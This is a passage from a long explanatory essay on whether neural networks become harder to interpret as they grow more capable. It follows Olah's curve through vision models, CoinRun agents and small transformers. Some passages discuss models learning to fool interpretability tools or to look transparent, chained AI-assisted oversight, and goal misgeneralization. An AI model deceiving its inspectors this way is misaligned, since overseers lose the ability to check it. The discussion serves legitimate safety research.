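2. Other kinds of model follow the same pattern, including systems with general ability.
3. The improvement continues until about human-level performance.
4. AI becomes AGI at roughly the point where the curve peaks.
5. If a model's concepts are clear, people can find them and use them to check the model.

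The second conclusion needs two more:

6. Past the peak, concepts stay clean and only become less familiar.
7. An overseer with AI help can understand these concepts, and people can tell whether the AI's explanations are right.

AlexNet and InceptionV1 reasonably support the claim about image classifiers, but the two networks also differ in width and architecture, which may explain part of the contrast.

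### From image classifiers to general systems

Ben Pace suggested in the comments that Olah was optimistic because he had made steady progress in understanding networks and saw no principled reason for it to stop. Olah called this a fair description. He then raised the standard objection himself, that vision models may be a special case. Critics had told him that his approach would fail on models that are very large, work with language, plan, or learn by reinforcement (trial and error guided by rewards). Olah thought this concern was reasonable, more so for some of these differences than for others, and admitted that progress might stop and the work might not help with more powerful systems.

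He countered that in 2013 nobody expected so much progress on vision models, and many people thought that really understanding them was impossible. He worried that critics were changing their standard by turning to other kinds of model once vision models began to look tractable.

Progress on vision models is a good reason to distrust confident claims that language models or planning systems can't be understood, but a weaker reason to believe the graph. It shows that researchers can get better at understanding a given kind of network. For the graph to be right, stronger networks must be easier to understand than weaker ones. Researchers could make steady progress on language models even if every new model were harder to understand than the last.

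Some doubt soon arose about whether the curve had the same shape for language models. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* quotes an exchange in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said that the smallest language models had turned out to be fairly easy to understand, unlike the smallest image models.

The best evidence in favour comes from chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined a system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself, without human games or labels. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level when its network is combined with a search through possible moves. The study found human chess concepts of "surprising complexity" inside the network, and human labels can't explain the match, as they might with ImageNet. However, the study tested whether the network had known human concepts, so it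 couldn't show how much of the network they account for. It described its results as far from a complete understanding. AlphaZero also plays only board games, which may leave less room for strange concepts than the rest of the world does.

### Human level, AGI and the labour of checking

No observation supports the premise that interpretability keeps improving until models reach human level. In 2019, no model came near people in general ability, and Olah was extrapolating from a trend in classifiers. Shah expected models to keep using human concepts well beyond human level, and the gap between his guess and Olah's gives some idea of how uncertain the location of the peak was.

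The premise that AGI arrives at the peak is also questionable, because AI systems develop unevenly. By the time a system matches people at its weakest skills, it may be far ahead at its strongest. It could have crisp, human concepts for planning a journey and alien ones for designing proteins. Interpretability might then fail in some areas before AI counts as general, and these could be the areas where its abilities are most dangerous.

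evhub added that usefulness up to AGI would still be worth a lot if one expects a "continuous takeoff", in which AI improves without sudden jumps. The reason is presumably that people would then have time to study systems near human level before facing much stronger ones. Shah made a related concession in the Alignment Newsletter and said that this part of his case was quite weak if progress comes in a sudden jump.

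Daniel Filan objected in his review of the post that even if a model's concepts are perfectly clear, someone has to find them. Olah's team had since published detailed work on the inside of a vision model, but it involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale. As a hypothetical example, if a researcher needed ten minutes to identify each feature, 10,000 features would take about ten months of full-time work. Ten million would take more than 800 years, not counting the time needed to study how the features are connected. So a model could rise on the graph because its concepts are cleaner while taking far longer to understand in full.

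A model might also resist inspection, and evhub limited the case for audits to models that aren't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Training a model on how it reaches its answers carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to look transparent without being so. The graph plots interpretability against model strength alone, but two equally strong models could differ greatly in interpretability if one had learned to fool the people inspecting it.

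### AlphaGo Zero and the final slope

A commenter called Ofer asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program and immediate predecessor of AlphaZero, belonged on the graph. The program was clearly past human performance, but it might be close to the peak or far down the slope.

Olah declined to place AlphaGo Zero on the curve. He wrote that without a lot of time to look inside the program, he could only engage in "wild speculation". He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack or wouldn't anticipate, but added that this was true even of ordinary vision models, from which he had learned a great deal about telling dogs apart. By that standard, some unfamiliar concepts appear before the peak, so the crisp and alien regions overlap. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. As he described it, the slope after the peak means that understanding takes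 more and more effort but never becomes impossible.

Filan found little sign that anyone had yet put in the effort. He wrote in his review that strong Go programs had changed how people play, but that players had learned from the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) likewise observed that research had concentrated on the moves such programs play. It used 10,000 annotated games to look for human Go concepts inside the networks, though this could only find concepts that players had already named.

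Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested something close to Olah's hope. They searched AlphaZero's chess network for directions in its activations that distinguish the moves it chose from inferior alternatives. They kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, solved positions that illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and then tried new ones.

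| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the enemy king's cover, and then retreated it. The grandmaster later called the idea clever. He solved none of the four positions for that concept before studying, and two of four new ones afterwards.

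The numbers are small. The first three players saw 12 positions in each round and the fourth saw 16, and the fourth got only one more right after studying. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group skipped the study phase, and the second set of positions may have been easier. At least one concept, valuing space over material, didn't get across at all. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before studying chose a different one on a new position afterwards.

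Still, the result fits Olah's picture of a slope. The concepts were unfamiliar and took work to extract, and some of the world's best players learned some of them. But Schut and colleagues had filtered out any concept that a second AI couldn't learn from examples, which probably removed many of the strangest. The experiment therefore shows that experts can learn some superhuman concepts, but it can't be used to estimate how many they couldn't learn.

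### Could the slope end in a wall?

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might locate such a distinction, measure when it is active and show that it changes the model's behaviour, yet be unable to say what it means. If so, the concepts past the peak could be perfectly clean and still be impossible for people to understand.

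Pierucci and colleagues' formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. If a network's internal states form an infinite set, there are uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups. There are only countably many finite descriptions, so most of these divisions can't be described. The argument doesn't show that any trained model uses an indescribable division, and they say that whether one does is a question for experiments.

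Real networks are finite, as they also note, so every division of their states has a finite description, if only a list of the states in one group. N possible states can be divided into two groups in 2^N ways. A layer of 100 neurons that are each on or off has about 10³⁰ states, so a typical division takes about 10³⁰ bits to write down. But the divisions a trained network computes aren't typical, because its parameters describe them. InceptionV1 has about seven million parameters, which describe everything it computes in roughly 28 megabytes at the usual precision.

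The barrier to understanding a real network is therefore effort, as Olah said, but the effort required could exceed what people can manage. Nobody understands a concept by reading 28 megabytes of weights, and if its shortest intelligible explanation were a million pages long, nobody could understand it in practice. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for such cases by finding internal structures that stay stable and affect behaviour while attempts to label them remain weak or keep changing.

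### An overseer with AI help

The second of evhub's inferences changes what the vertical axis measures. Olah was plotting how well people understand a model, and an amplified overseer is a person together with AI systems. Even if the overseer's curve never falls, the decline is real for someone who wants to understand a model unaided. It is an artefact only if it doesn't matter who understands the model, so long as somebody trustworthy does.

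Shah had proposed something similar, in which people oversee systems up to about ten times as intelligent as themselves, and those systems then take over the oversight of stronger ones. This extends human oversight only if every handover works. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, five in a row would succeed about 59% of the time.

AI systems now do some of this work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study that Hubinger co-wrote at Anthropic, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first copy receives an activation from the original model and describes it in words. The second sees only the words and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

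share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. But the descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king the text never mentions. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of a planned rhyme and fed the difference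 back into the model. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

This supports the idea that AI can make a strong model more readable. It is far from meeting Goh's standard, since a description that loses 20 to 40% of the variance at one layer could hardly replace the network. It also doesn't settle what happens with alien concepts. If a concept has no name in any human language, the first copy has to paraphrase it, and the score will probably fall. But the score also falls when a familiar concept is badly described, so we can't tell from a low score alone which has happened.

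Other studies have asked AI agents to explain circuits in language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found their explanations useful, though no single model was consistently best. It also noted that on well-known circuits, an agent may be recalling the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared AI explanations with human researchers' explanations on six circuit-analysis tasks. The explanations often seemed to agree, and in some cases the AI explanation was more accurate than the published one. But human explanations can be incomplete or subjective, so agreement with them is a poor measure of quality.

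That problem gets worse past the peak. Researchers had already explained all six of those circuits, so they could compare the AI's explanation with a known answer, which they couldn't do for a truly alien concept. They would have to test the explanation's consequences instead, such as whether it correctly predicts what the model does on new inputs. Goh's replacement test would also still work, because it only compares accuracy, but the replacement could pass without anyone understanding how it works.

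## Evidence from the Distill articles and Olah's own restatement, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020, four months after evhub's post, Olah's team at OpenAI began a series of Distill articles about the neurons of InceptionV1. The first, Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In*, mainly claims that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It does not include the graph or claim that stronger models are easier to understand.

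The series is still relevant to the curve because InceptionV1 is the strongest model on Olah's list and the nearest to the peak. If its concepts turned out to be muddled, little evidence would remain for the region of crisp abstractions. But a close study of one model can't show how interpretability changes with capability.

### How clean is InceptionV1?

The curve detectors are the best case. Olah and colleagues tested them in seven ways. They optimised pictures for these neurons, collected the photographs that activated them most, and drew artificial curves at many angles. They rotated photographs and saw one detector stop responding as the next one started. They read the incoming weights and checked that later neurons used the detectors to recognise related shapes, such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata,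 Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this last test in full. The handmade neurons responded to curves of many sizes and angles in much the same way as the trained ones.

This is much stronger evidence than a high score in *Network Dissection*, where a neuron passes if it overlaps slightly with a labelled concept. But it took years of work and covers one family of neurons in an early layer.

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, although they called this evidence anecdotal. So AlexNet and InceptionV1 share readable early features, even though Olah considered InceptionV1 noticeably easier to understand. If he was right, the difference probably lies in the later layers, which represent things like heads and wheels. The curve may describe those layers fairly well but hardly apply to the early ones.

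Curves are also an easy target, since biologists had already found curve detectors in animals' brains. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons that nobody on the team had predicted. They are in an early layer of InceptionV1 and respond to fine detail beside smooth texture. The paper therefore addresses the worry that researchers only understand the features they already expected to find.

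Their wiring is simple. The layers before them contain one group of neurons that respond to fine texture and another group that respond to smooth areas. A detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" has positive weights from the fine-texture neurons on the left and the smooth-area neurons on the right, and negative weights from each group on the opposite side. Other detectors use the same two groups in a rotated arrangement. Eight of the 20 neurons in the next layer that depend most on these detectors help to find boundaries.

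This gives some support to Olah's hope that people can learn unfamiliar concepts with effort. But it is a mild case, because the concept takes only a sentence to explain once someone has pointed it out, and photographers already have a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background. AlexNet has the same detectors, so even a network far below human level can have concepts that surprise people.

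The polysemantic neurons are evidence against a clean peak in the curve. In evhub's account of the valley, weak models use muddled substitutes because they can't represent the right concept. But InceptionV1 has a pure car neuron and still spreads the car feature over dog neurons in the next layer, so a network can have the right concept and store it in a way that is hard to read. Superposition is therefore a rival explanation for some of the muddle in weaker models too.

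By October 2021, Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's distinct neurons, or roughly 3,000 of about 10,000. He gave the figure in a call for research proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which abergal (2021) posted as part of *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. He also wrote that no other network was nearly as well understood. A model near the peak of the curve was therefore still mostly unexplained after years of expert attention, though some of the remaining neurons may simply not have been studied yet.

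### Agents that play CoinRun

The only experiment from this period that measured interpretability across a range of models used a video game. Jacob Hilton led the work at OpenAI and published it in Distill in November 2020. Olah co-authored the paper and guided the project.

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level, dodging enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to collect a coin at the far end. Software generates the levels at random. Hilton's team trained a network with five convolutional layers to play by trial and error. Its only input is the current screen, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and it has no memory of earlier screens.

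The network produces a probability for each possible move and a number called the value, which estimates how likely the agent is to get the coin, with a small discount for delay:

value ≈ average of 0.999^T

Here T is the number of time steps until the agent reaches the coin, and a failed attempt counts as zero. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the value should be about 0.90.

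To find features, the team worked out how much each activation in a hidden layer contributes to the value. One could multiply each activation by the value's current sensitivity to it, but this can count the same contribution twice. Suppose the value were the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The sensitivities are 3 and 2, so the method credits each activation with 6, which makes 12 in total when the value is only 6. The team used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size:

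contribution of activation i = aᵢ × (average sensitivity of the value to aᵢ)

In the example, the average sensitivities are 1.5 and 1, so each activation gets a contribution of 3, and the contributions add up to the correct total. The team then combined activations with similar patterns of contribution into a few features, and coloured the screen to show where each feature affected the value. In a well-trained agent, the features corresponded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

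An experiment gave good evidence for these labels. The team edited the weights so that later layers ignored the buzzsaw feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws caused it to fail 0.37% of levels before the edit and 12.76% afterwards, while other kinds of failure barely changed. But when the team instead made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so it evidently had ways to detect buzzsaws other than this feature.

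### The diversity hypothesis

Only the third of the five convolutional layers had features that Hilton's team could easily interpret. This layer represents objects and their positions, which CoinRun randomises. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular combinations of colours. The game also has only a few simple rules, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

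This pattern led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually learns readable features at a given level, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They included "only if" because a model trained on narrow data can do well by memorising, so training doesn't push it to develop general features. They meant "if" more loosely. Diverse data can't produce a readable feature that is irrelevant to the task, but the team expected that when readable features were missing, the cause would usually be too little diversity.

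"Understanding RL Vision" tested the idea by training agents with the same architecture on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each of seven settings. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent without being told the number of levels. They judged whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the agent's value estimate made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect.

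| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable (average) | Lowest and highest of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
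| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

The overall trend is far larger than the disagreement between the researchers, which was considerable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Without the 52.5% rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% and the small dip at 300 would disappear, so the dip is not good evidence of a valley.

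Hilton's team acknowledged that the ratings were subjective and that the raters could partly guess which agents had trained on few levels, because those agents' value estimates rose smoothly as they approached the end of a memorised level. The team also stopped rating when the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

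Another problem is that the ratings partly measure whether an agent plays sensibly, which unsurprisingly goes together with success on new levels. An agent that has memorised 100 levels uses background objects as landmarks to work out how far it has got. The raters marked such features down because the background shouldn't matter in a general strategy, even though the team seems to have understood quite well how the agent used it.

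### Data, capacity and the valley

Olah's graph plots interpretability against model strength, and which CoinRun agents count as stronger depends on the levels used to test them. The agents with more readable features do far better on unseen levels, but when each agent is tested on its own training levels, those with the least readable features do slightly better. Researchers usually judge a model on new examples, and by that measure the results fit the rising part of the curve.

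They don't support the reason evhub gave for the rise, however. All 14 agents had the same architecture and therefore the same capacity. The agents trained on 100,000 levels developed readable features, which shows that this capacity was enough. In this experiment, then, the muddled features in the agents trained on 100 levels came from narrow data.

One detail of the design suggests that extra capacity can make a network less interpretable without making it noticeably stronger. Hilton's team started from an existing architecture and cut its convolutional layers from 12 to five, with no noticeable loss of performance. They thought this change had helped interpretability more than any other, because it concentrated the object features in one layer, whereas the deeper network spread them over several and mixed them with less readable ones. They didn't report ratings for the deeper network,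 so this is only their impression.

The diversity hypothesis gives a reason to credit richer data for the jump in clarity from the CIFAR networks to AlexNet. It less easily explains why InceptionV1 is clearer than AlexNet, because both were trained on ImageNet. Capacity, or some other effect of architecture, could still explain that difference.

The two ideas also imply different things about stronger AI. On Olah's graph, interpretability peaks near human level and then declines, whereas the diversity hypothesis gives human level no special role. If the hypothesis is right, models should keep getting easier to interpret as their training becomes more varied. Hilton's team suggested that interpretability might become easier as models learn more complex tasks. They did not test an agent for concepts beyond human understanding, and CoinRun would be a poor environment for finding them.

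The hypothesis already had difficulties within CoinRun. Feature visualization, which works well on InceptionV1, produced only featureless clouds of colour for CoinRun agents beyond the first layer. The team suspected that the game looked too uniform, so they retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics and tried adding noise, but neither helped. They concluded that what matters may be how much diversity the task forces a model to deal with. An agent can ignore varied graphics if a few pixels are still enough to identify a buzzsaw. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because one must know in advance which kinds of diversity will count.

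They also asked, but did not answer, whether a big enough model might develop interpretable features through double descent, even without diverse data. Double descent is the finding that models' errors on new examples can first rise and then fall again as the models grow. An experiment on that question would vary capacity directly, so it would come much closer to testing evhub's explanation of the valley than the CoinRun study did.

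Later work on the game supports the general idea and shows a limit of reading features. In the ordinary version, the coin is always at the far end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained on this version learn to run to the end and typically ignore a coin placed in the middle. Agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for it wherever it was. When the coin's position never varies, training does not distinguish "coin" from "end of the level".

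Hilton's team had noticed a similar ambiguity. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, so an agent that should raise its value estimate by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In the ordinary game, finding a feature that clearly detects coins and raises the value estimate therefore doesn't prove that the agent seeks the coin, though that would be a reasonable conclusion to draw.

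### The curve retold in 2021

Olah returned to the graph's ideas in his August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. By then he had left OpenAI and was working at Anthropic. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how anyone could hope to understand models with so many parameters. Olah replied that larger networks contain more features and circuits to study, but that these often become "crisper and easier to understand". He said weak models tend to represent things in a confused way that tangles many of them together.

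Wiblin suggested that weak models might be cramming several concepts into the same place for lack of room. Olah thought this was probably part of it, but added the explanation from evhub's post that weak models may not have the computational capacity to build the right abstractions. He called Hilton's work "maybe the most rigorous result pointing in this direction", but noted that it was a little different because it varied data diversity.

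That is a fair description of the evidence at the time, and it shows how thin the evidence was. The best available result came from a study of 14 agents playing one simple game, with ratings by two members of the team. The study held capacity fixed. Olah had also helped to direct it, so it wasn't an independent check on his view.

Another possible piece of evidence was CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. Olah had recently studied it with Goh and colleagues in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). In the interview, he described neurons much more abstract than anything he had seen in earlier vision models. One responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana". Others respond to seasons, emotions or regions of the world.

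CLIP can handle a much wider range of images than InceptionV1, so these neurons fit the idea that concepts become more human as models improve. But CLIP learned to match images with captions that people wrote, and this training strongly favored human concepts however capable the model was. Olah didn't offer CLIP as support for the curve. He mostly stressed how wrong his guesses would have been, since about 5% of the model's last layer turned out to deal with geography.

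Later in the interview, Olah described most of the curve. He asked Wiblin to imagine a network that starts out very confused, with bad abstractions, and becomes crisper and easier to understand. He said there might then be a threshold, past human capacity, where its thoughts become too alien for people to understand. He left out linear regression and the other simple models, so his account begins in the valley. People now call this shape an inverted U, though Olah didn't use that name in the interview.

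Olah also changed his description of the curve's right-hand end. In his 2019 comments, he expected people to need more and more effort to grasp alien abstractions. In the interview, he allowed that there might be a point where people "just can't understand them at all". A steady increase in effort would give researchers some warning, because each new model would take longer to explain than the last, but a sharp limit might give none.

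He presented all this as something one could imagine, and called the location of the turning point an empirical question. Answering it would require measuring interpretability in models on both sides of the peak. But Olah was wary of measures that reduce a network to a single number. He compared them to describing a car with five numbers, which may be useful for some purposes but wouldn't help anyone build one. That is a reasonable defence of studying neurons closely, but plotting interpretability on a single axis requires the kind of measure he distrusted.

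Olah added that, even if still stronger systems were beyond understanding, it would be "a pretty big safety win" to understand human-level and somewhat stronger systems well enough to be confident that they are safe. This goal is more modest than evhub's idea of using AI help to prevent the final decline. It depends less on the exact shape of the far right of the graph than on whether the peak is high enough, and lasts long enough, for people to learn what they need.

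Olah also described fallback positions in which partial understanding could be useful. If researchers can't understand a whole model, they might understand the part that reasons about people and check whether the model is being manipulative. If that is too hard, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give them a chance to retrain the model, or at least a better idea of how common such problems are. Each of these requires a different level on the vertical axis, so interpretability doesn't stop being worth doing at any single point on the slope.

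### Thoughts people can't think

A listener had asked whether a superintelligent system might be too complex for people to understand. Olah pointed out that some models are already better than people in narrow ways, and repeated that he had learned about dogs from image classifiers.

He then quoted a talk by Bret Victor, a designer of software tools. Victor starts from the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that there may be thoughts people can't think, just as there are sounds they can't hear. Victor answers that people learned about those sounds by building instruments, such as the oscilloscope, which turns ultrasound into a line on a screen. Olah suggested that interpretability tools could similarly convert a model's strange abstractions into a form that suits human minds.

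The analogy is encouraging but incomplete. An oscilloscope makes ultrasound visible, and the theory that explains ordinary sound also explains the picture. For an alien abstraction, people may have no such theory. Feature visualization already produces some pictures that people can't interpret. The approach worked for high-low frequency detectors, but the explanation there was short and used familiar ideas.

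Wiblin objected that very foreign abstractions might take far more work to understand than a dog detector. Olah agreed that this was possible, but said that many very intelligent people think so clearly that they are easy to follow. Some people are like this, which suggests that better thinking need not look more complicated. However, they share most of their concepts with their listeners and usually try to make themselves understood. Training rewards a network for its outputs, and nothing in training makes its internal workings easy for people to understand.

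### From 50,000 parameters to hundreds of billions

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was most afraid his research might fail because of scale. The largest circuit his team had carefully understood, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters is four million times the size of that circuit.

Olah's reasons for hope included crisper features and repeated structure. Many curve detectors are rotated copies of one another with the same pattern of weights, so researchers can study one and understand the rest. This repetition made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. Even if the same reduction applied throughout a 200-billion-parameter model, which is optimistic, the remaining gap would be a factor of 80,000.

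Olah had other ideas for closing it. Researchers might find larger structures in a network, like the tissues and organs of a body, and examine only the ones that matter for safety. Society could pay 1,000 people to audit an important model. He was less keen on using AI to automate the work, partly because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves and partly because the proposals he had heard seemed immature. Overall, he put his chance of success at somewhat more than 50%, and said he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

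Even if features are crisper, researchers still have to find them all, as Filan objected in response to evhub's post. If each feature in a large model took half as long to understand as one in a small model, but the large model had 1,000 times as many features, understanding the whole model would take 500 times as much work.

He was also unsure that crispness would last. Polysemantic neurons occur in medium-sized networks, and he didn't know whether they would disappear in very large ones. A larger model has more neurons, but it also has more features worth storing. If the number of useful features grows as fast as the number of neurons, many neurons will still have to represent several features each. A model could then have very good concepts and still have neurons as polysemantic as a weaker model's.

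Olah suggested that a crowded network might also contain features spread so thinly that each has only a tiny effect on any one neuron, which would make them very hard to find by studying neurons one at a time. In his research prompt later that year, he gave an example of how crowding can hinder an audit. An auditor can conclude that a model is biased if a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", but can't easily conclude this if a neuron for "wheel", "female" and "tree" excites one for "car", "nurse" and "waterfall".

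## Small language models and Olah's reassessment of the graph

On Olah's list of image models, interpretation gets harder as soon as a digit classifier gains a hidden layer. Small language models seem to be different. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December 2022, quotes Neel Nanda's objection to the graph. He pointed out that tiny transformers are easier to understand than large ones, so he did not think the graph was correct for language.

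Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of ordinary neurons sit between them. Large models have dozens of layers of each kind, while the models researchers found easy to interpret have one or two.

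### What researchers had understood

The simplest of these models have attention but no neurons. One with a single attention layer amounts to a large table of three-token patterns, which Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic called skip-trigrams. For instance, if "keep" occurs earlier in the text and the current token is "in", the model might raise the probability that "mind" comes next. Several patterns can apply at once, and a strong one may then block a weaker one.

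A model with two attention layers can also learn to continue repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier and the current token is "Neel", a component called an induction head finds the token that followed "Neel" last time and predicts it again. Nanda described these components in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He and his colleagues found them first in a two-layer model and then in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and he later saw them in one with 70 billion. Researchers therefore learned something about large models from tiny ones, but an induction head performs only one function, so finding it in a large model leaves most of that model unexplained.

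### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda was most confident about a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo 113. Such addition works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums and has to get the others right too.

Nanda and his co-authors showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that the network represents each number as an angle. If a full turn is 113 steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, which is the angle for 37.

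The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. With w as the size of one step, it combines two numbers a and b using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which its output weights compute with one more identity, as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) explains:

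score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1, but with steps of 3.19 degrees, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore does the calculation with five different step sizes and adds up the scores. If one of the other steps is 40 times as large, an answer that is off by one misses by 127 degrees and scores −0.61. An answer that is off by 17 scores 0.99 with that larger step but only 0.59 with the small one. Only the right answer scores 1 with every step size, so it has the highest total.

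The evidence for this account is unusually direct. The weights and activations vary in regular waves, and the output weights use about ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each step size. When Nanda and his co-authors replaced parts of the network with the exact formulas, performance did not drop and sometimes improved. This comes close to passing Gabriel Goh's replacement test.

Later work found that networks can also learn a different method for the same task, which researchers nicknamed "pizza" to contrast it with this "clock". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can contain several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changes to the training settings led to different circuits. So even for this task, researchers can't assume that a second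 network works like the first.

Modular addition is also a very favourable case, because the task has an exact answer and the network does nothing else. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how full language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as input. He found interesting patterns immediately, but his explanation failed when he returned to ordinary text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things. Small networks can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that researchers had made little progress with layers of neurons in small networks trained on real data.

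### "Not past the valley yet"

The LessWrong user replied that Nanda's observation fits the graph. Simple models are supposed to be easy to understand, and a one-layer transformer is simple. Larger transformers might be harder to understand because they have not yet got past the valley. The user had imagined GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, somewhere near the bottom of the valley.

This reply is consistent with the drawing, but so is almost anything else. If a researcher measures three models in order of strength, interpretability can fall twice, rise twice, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. All four patterns fit a curve that falls, rises and falls again, unless someone has specified where the models are on it. Four models allow eight patterns, and only one of them, a rise followed by a fall and another rise, contradicts the curve.

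Only the mark for human performance limits this freedom. The curve peaks there, so models should become easier to understand before they reach it. If models keep getting stronger and stay hard to understand, defenders of the graph have to fit the whole rise into a shorter and shorter stretch, or change what they mean by human performance.

Some commenters revised the graph further. One suggested that the simple model that is easiest to interpret would be something like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and that every model considered so far had only gone deeper into the valley. Another doubted that GPT-style models would ever get out, because predicting scraped internet text is such an odd way to learn about the world. If language models never leave the valley, the graph makes the same predictions about them as a steady decline in interpretability would.

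The user's one testable expectation was that GPT-2 might be too small to have a single concept for "cheese" and "fromage", whereas a larger model would have one. In January 2024, Anthropic reported finding features in models with billions of parameters that each respond to one idea, such as uniqueness, in many languages. This fits the expectation, but the results were preliminary and did not include a comparison with GPT-2.

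### Share or amount?

Another commenter tried to rescue the curve by changing its vertical axis to "total interpretable capabilities". The relation between the two axes is simple:

amount understood = share understood × total capability

In an invented example, people might understand 90% of a tiny model with 10 units of capability, 5% of a medium one with 100 and 2% of a large one with 1,000. The share they understand falls at every step, as Nanda's observation suggests. But the amount they understand falls from 9 units to 5 and then rises to 20, forming a valley.

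This is a clever way to reconcile the two views, but nobody in the discussion explained how to count capabilities, and the shape of the curve depends on the unit. The two axes also suit different purposes. Someone who wants to learn from a model, as in microscope AI, cares about the amount explained, while an auditor has to worry about what remains unexplained, which in this example grows from 1 unit to 95 and then to 980.

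### Olah's reply

Olah replied under the post in about January 2023, when the graph had been public for more than three years. He wrote that people "shouldn't take this graph too seriously", that he had never been confident in it, and that the idea "may or may not be true".

Olah still saw some kind of trend in his series of image models, but he now offered six possible explanations for it. The first was the explanation behind the original graph. He suspected that several of the six contributed.

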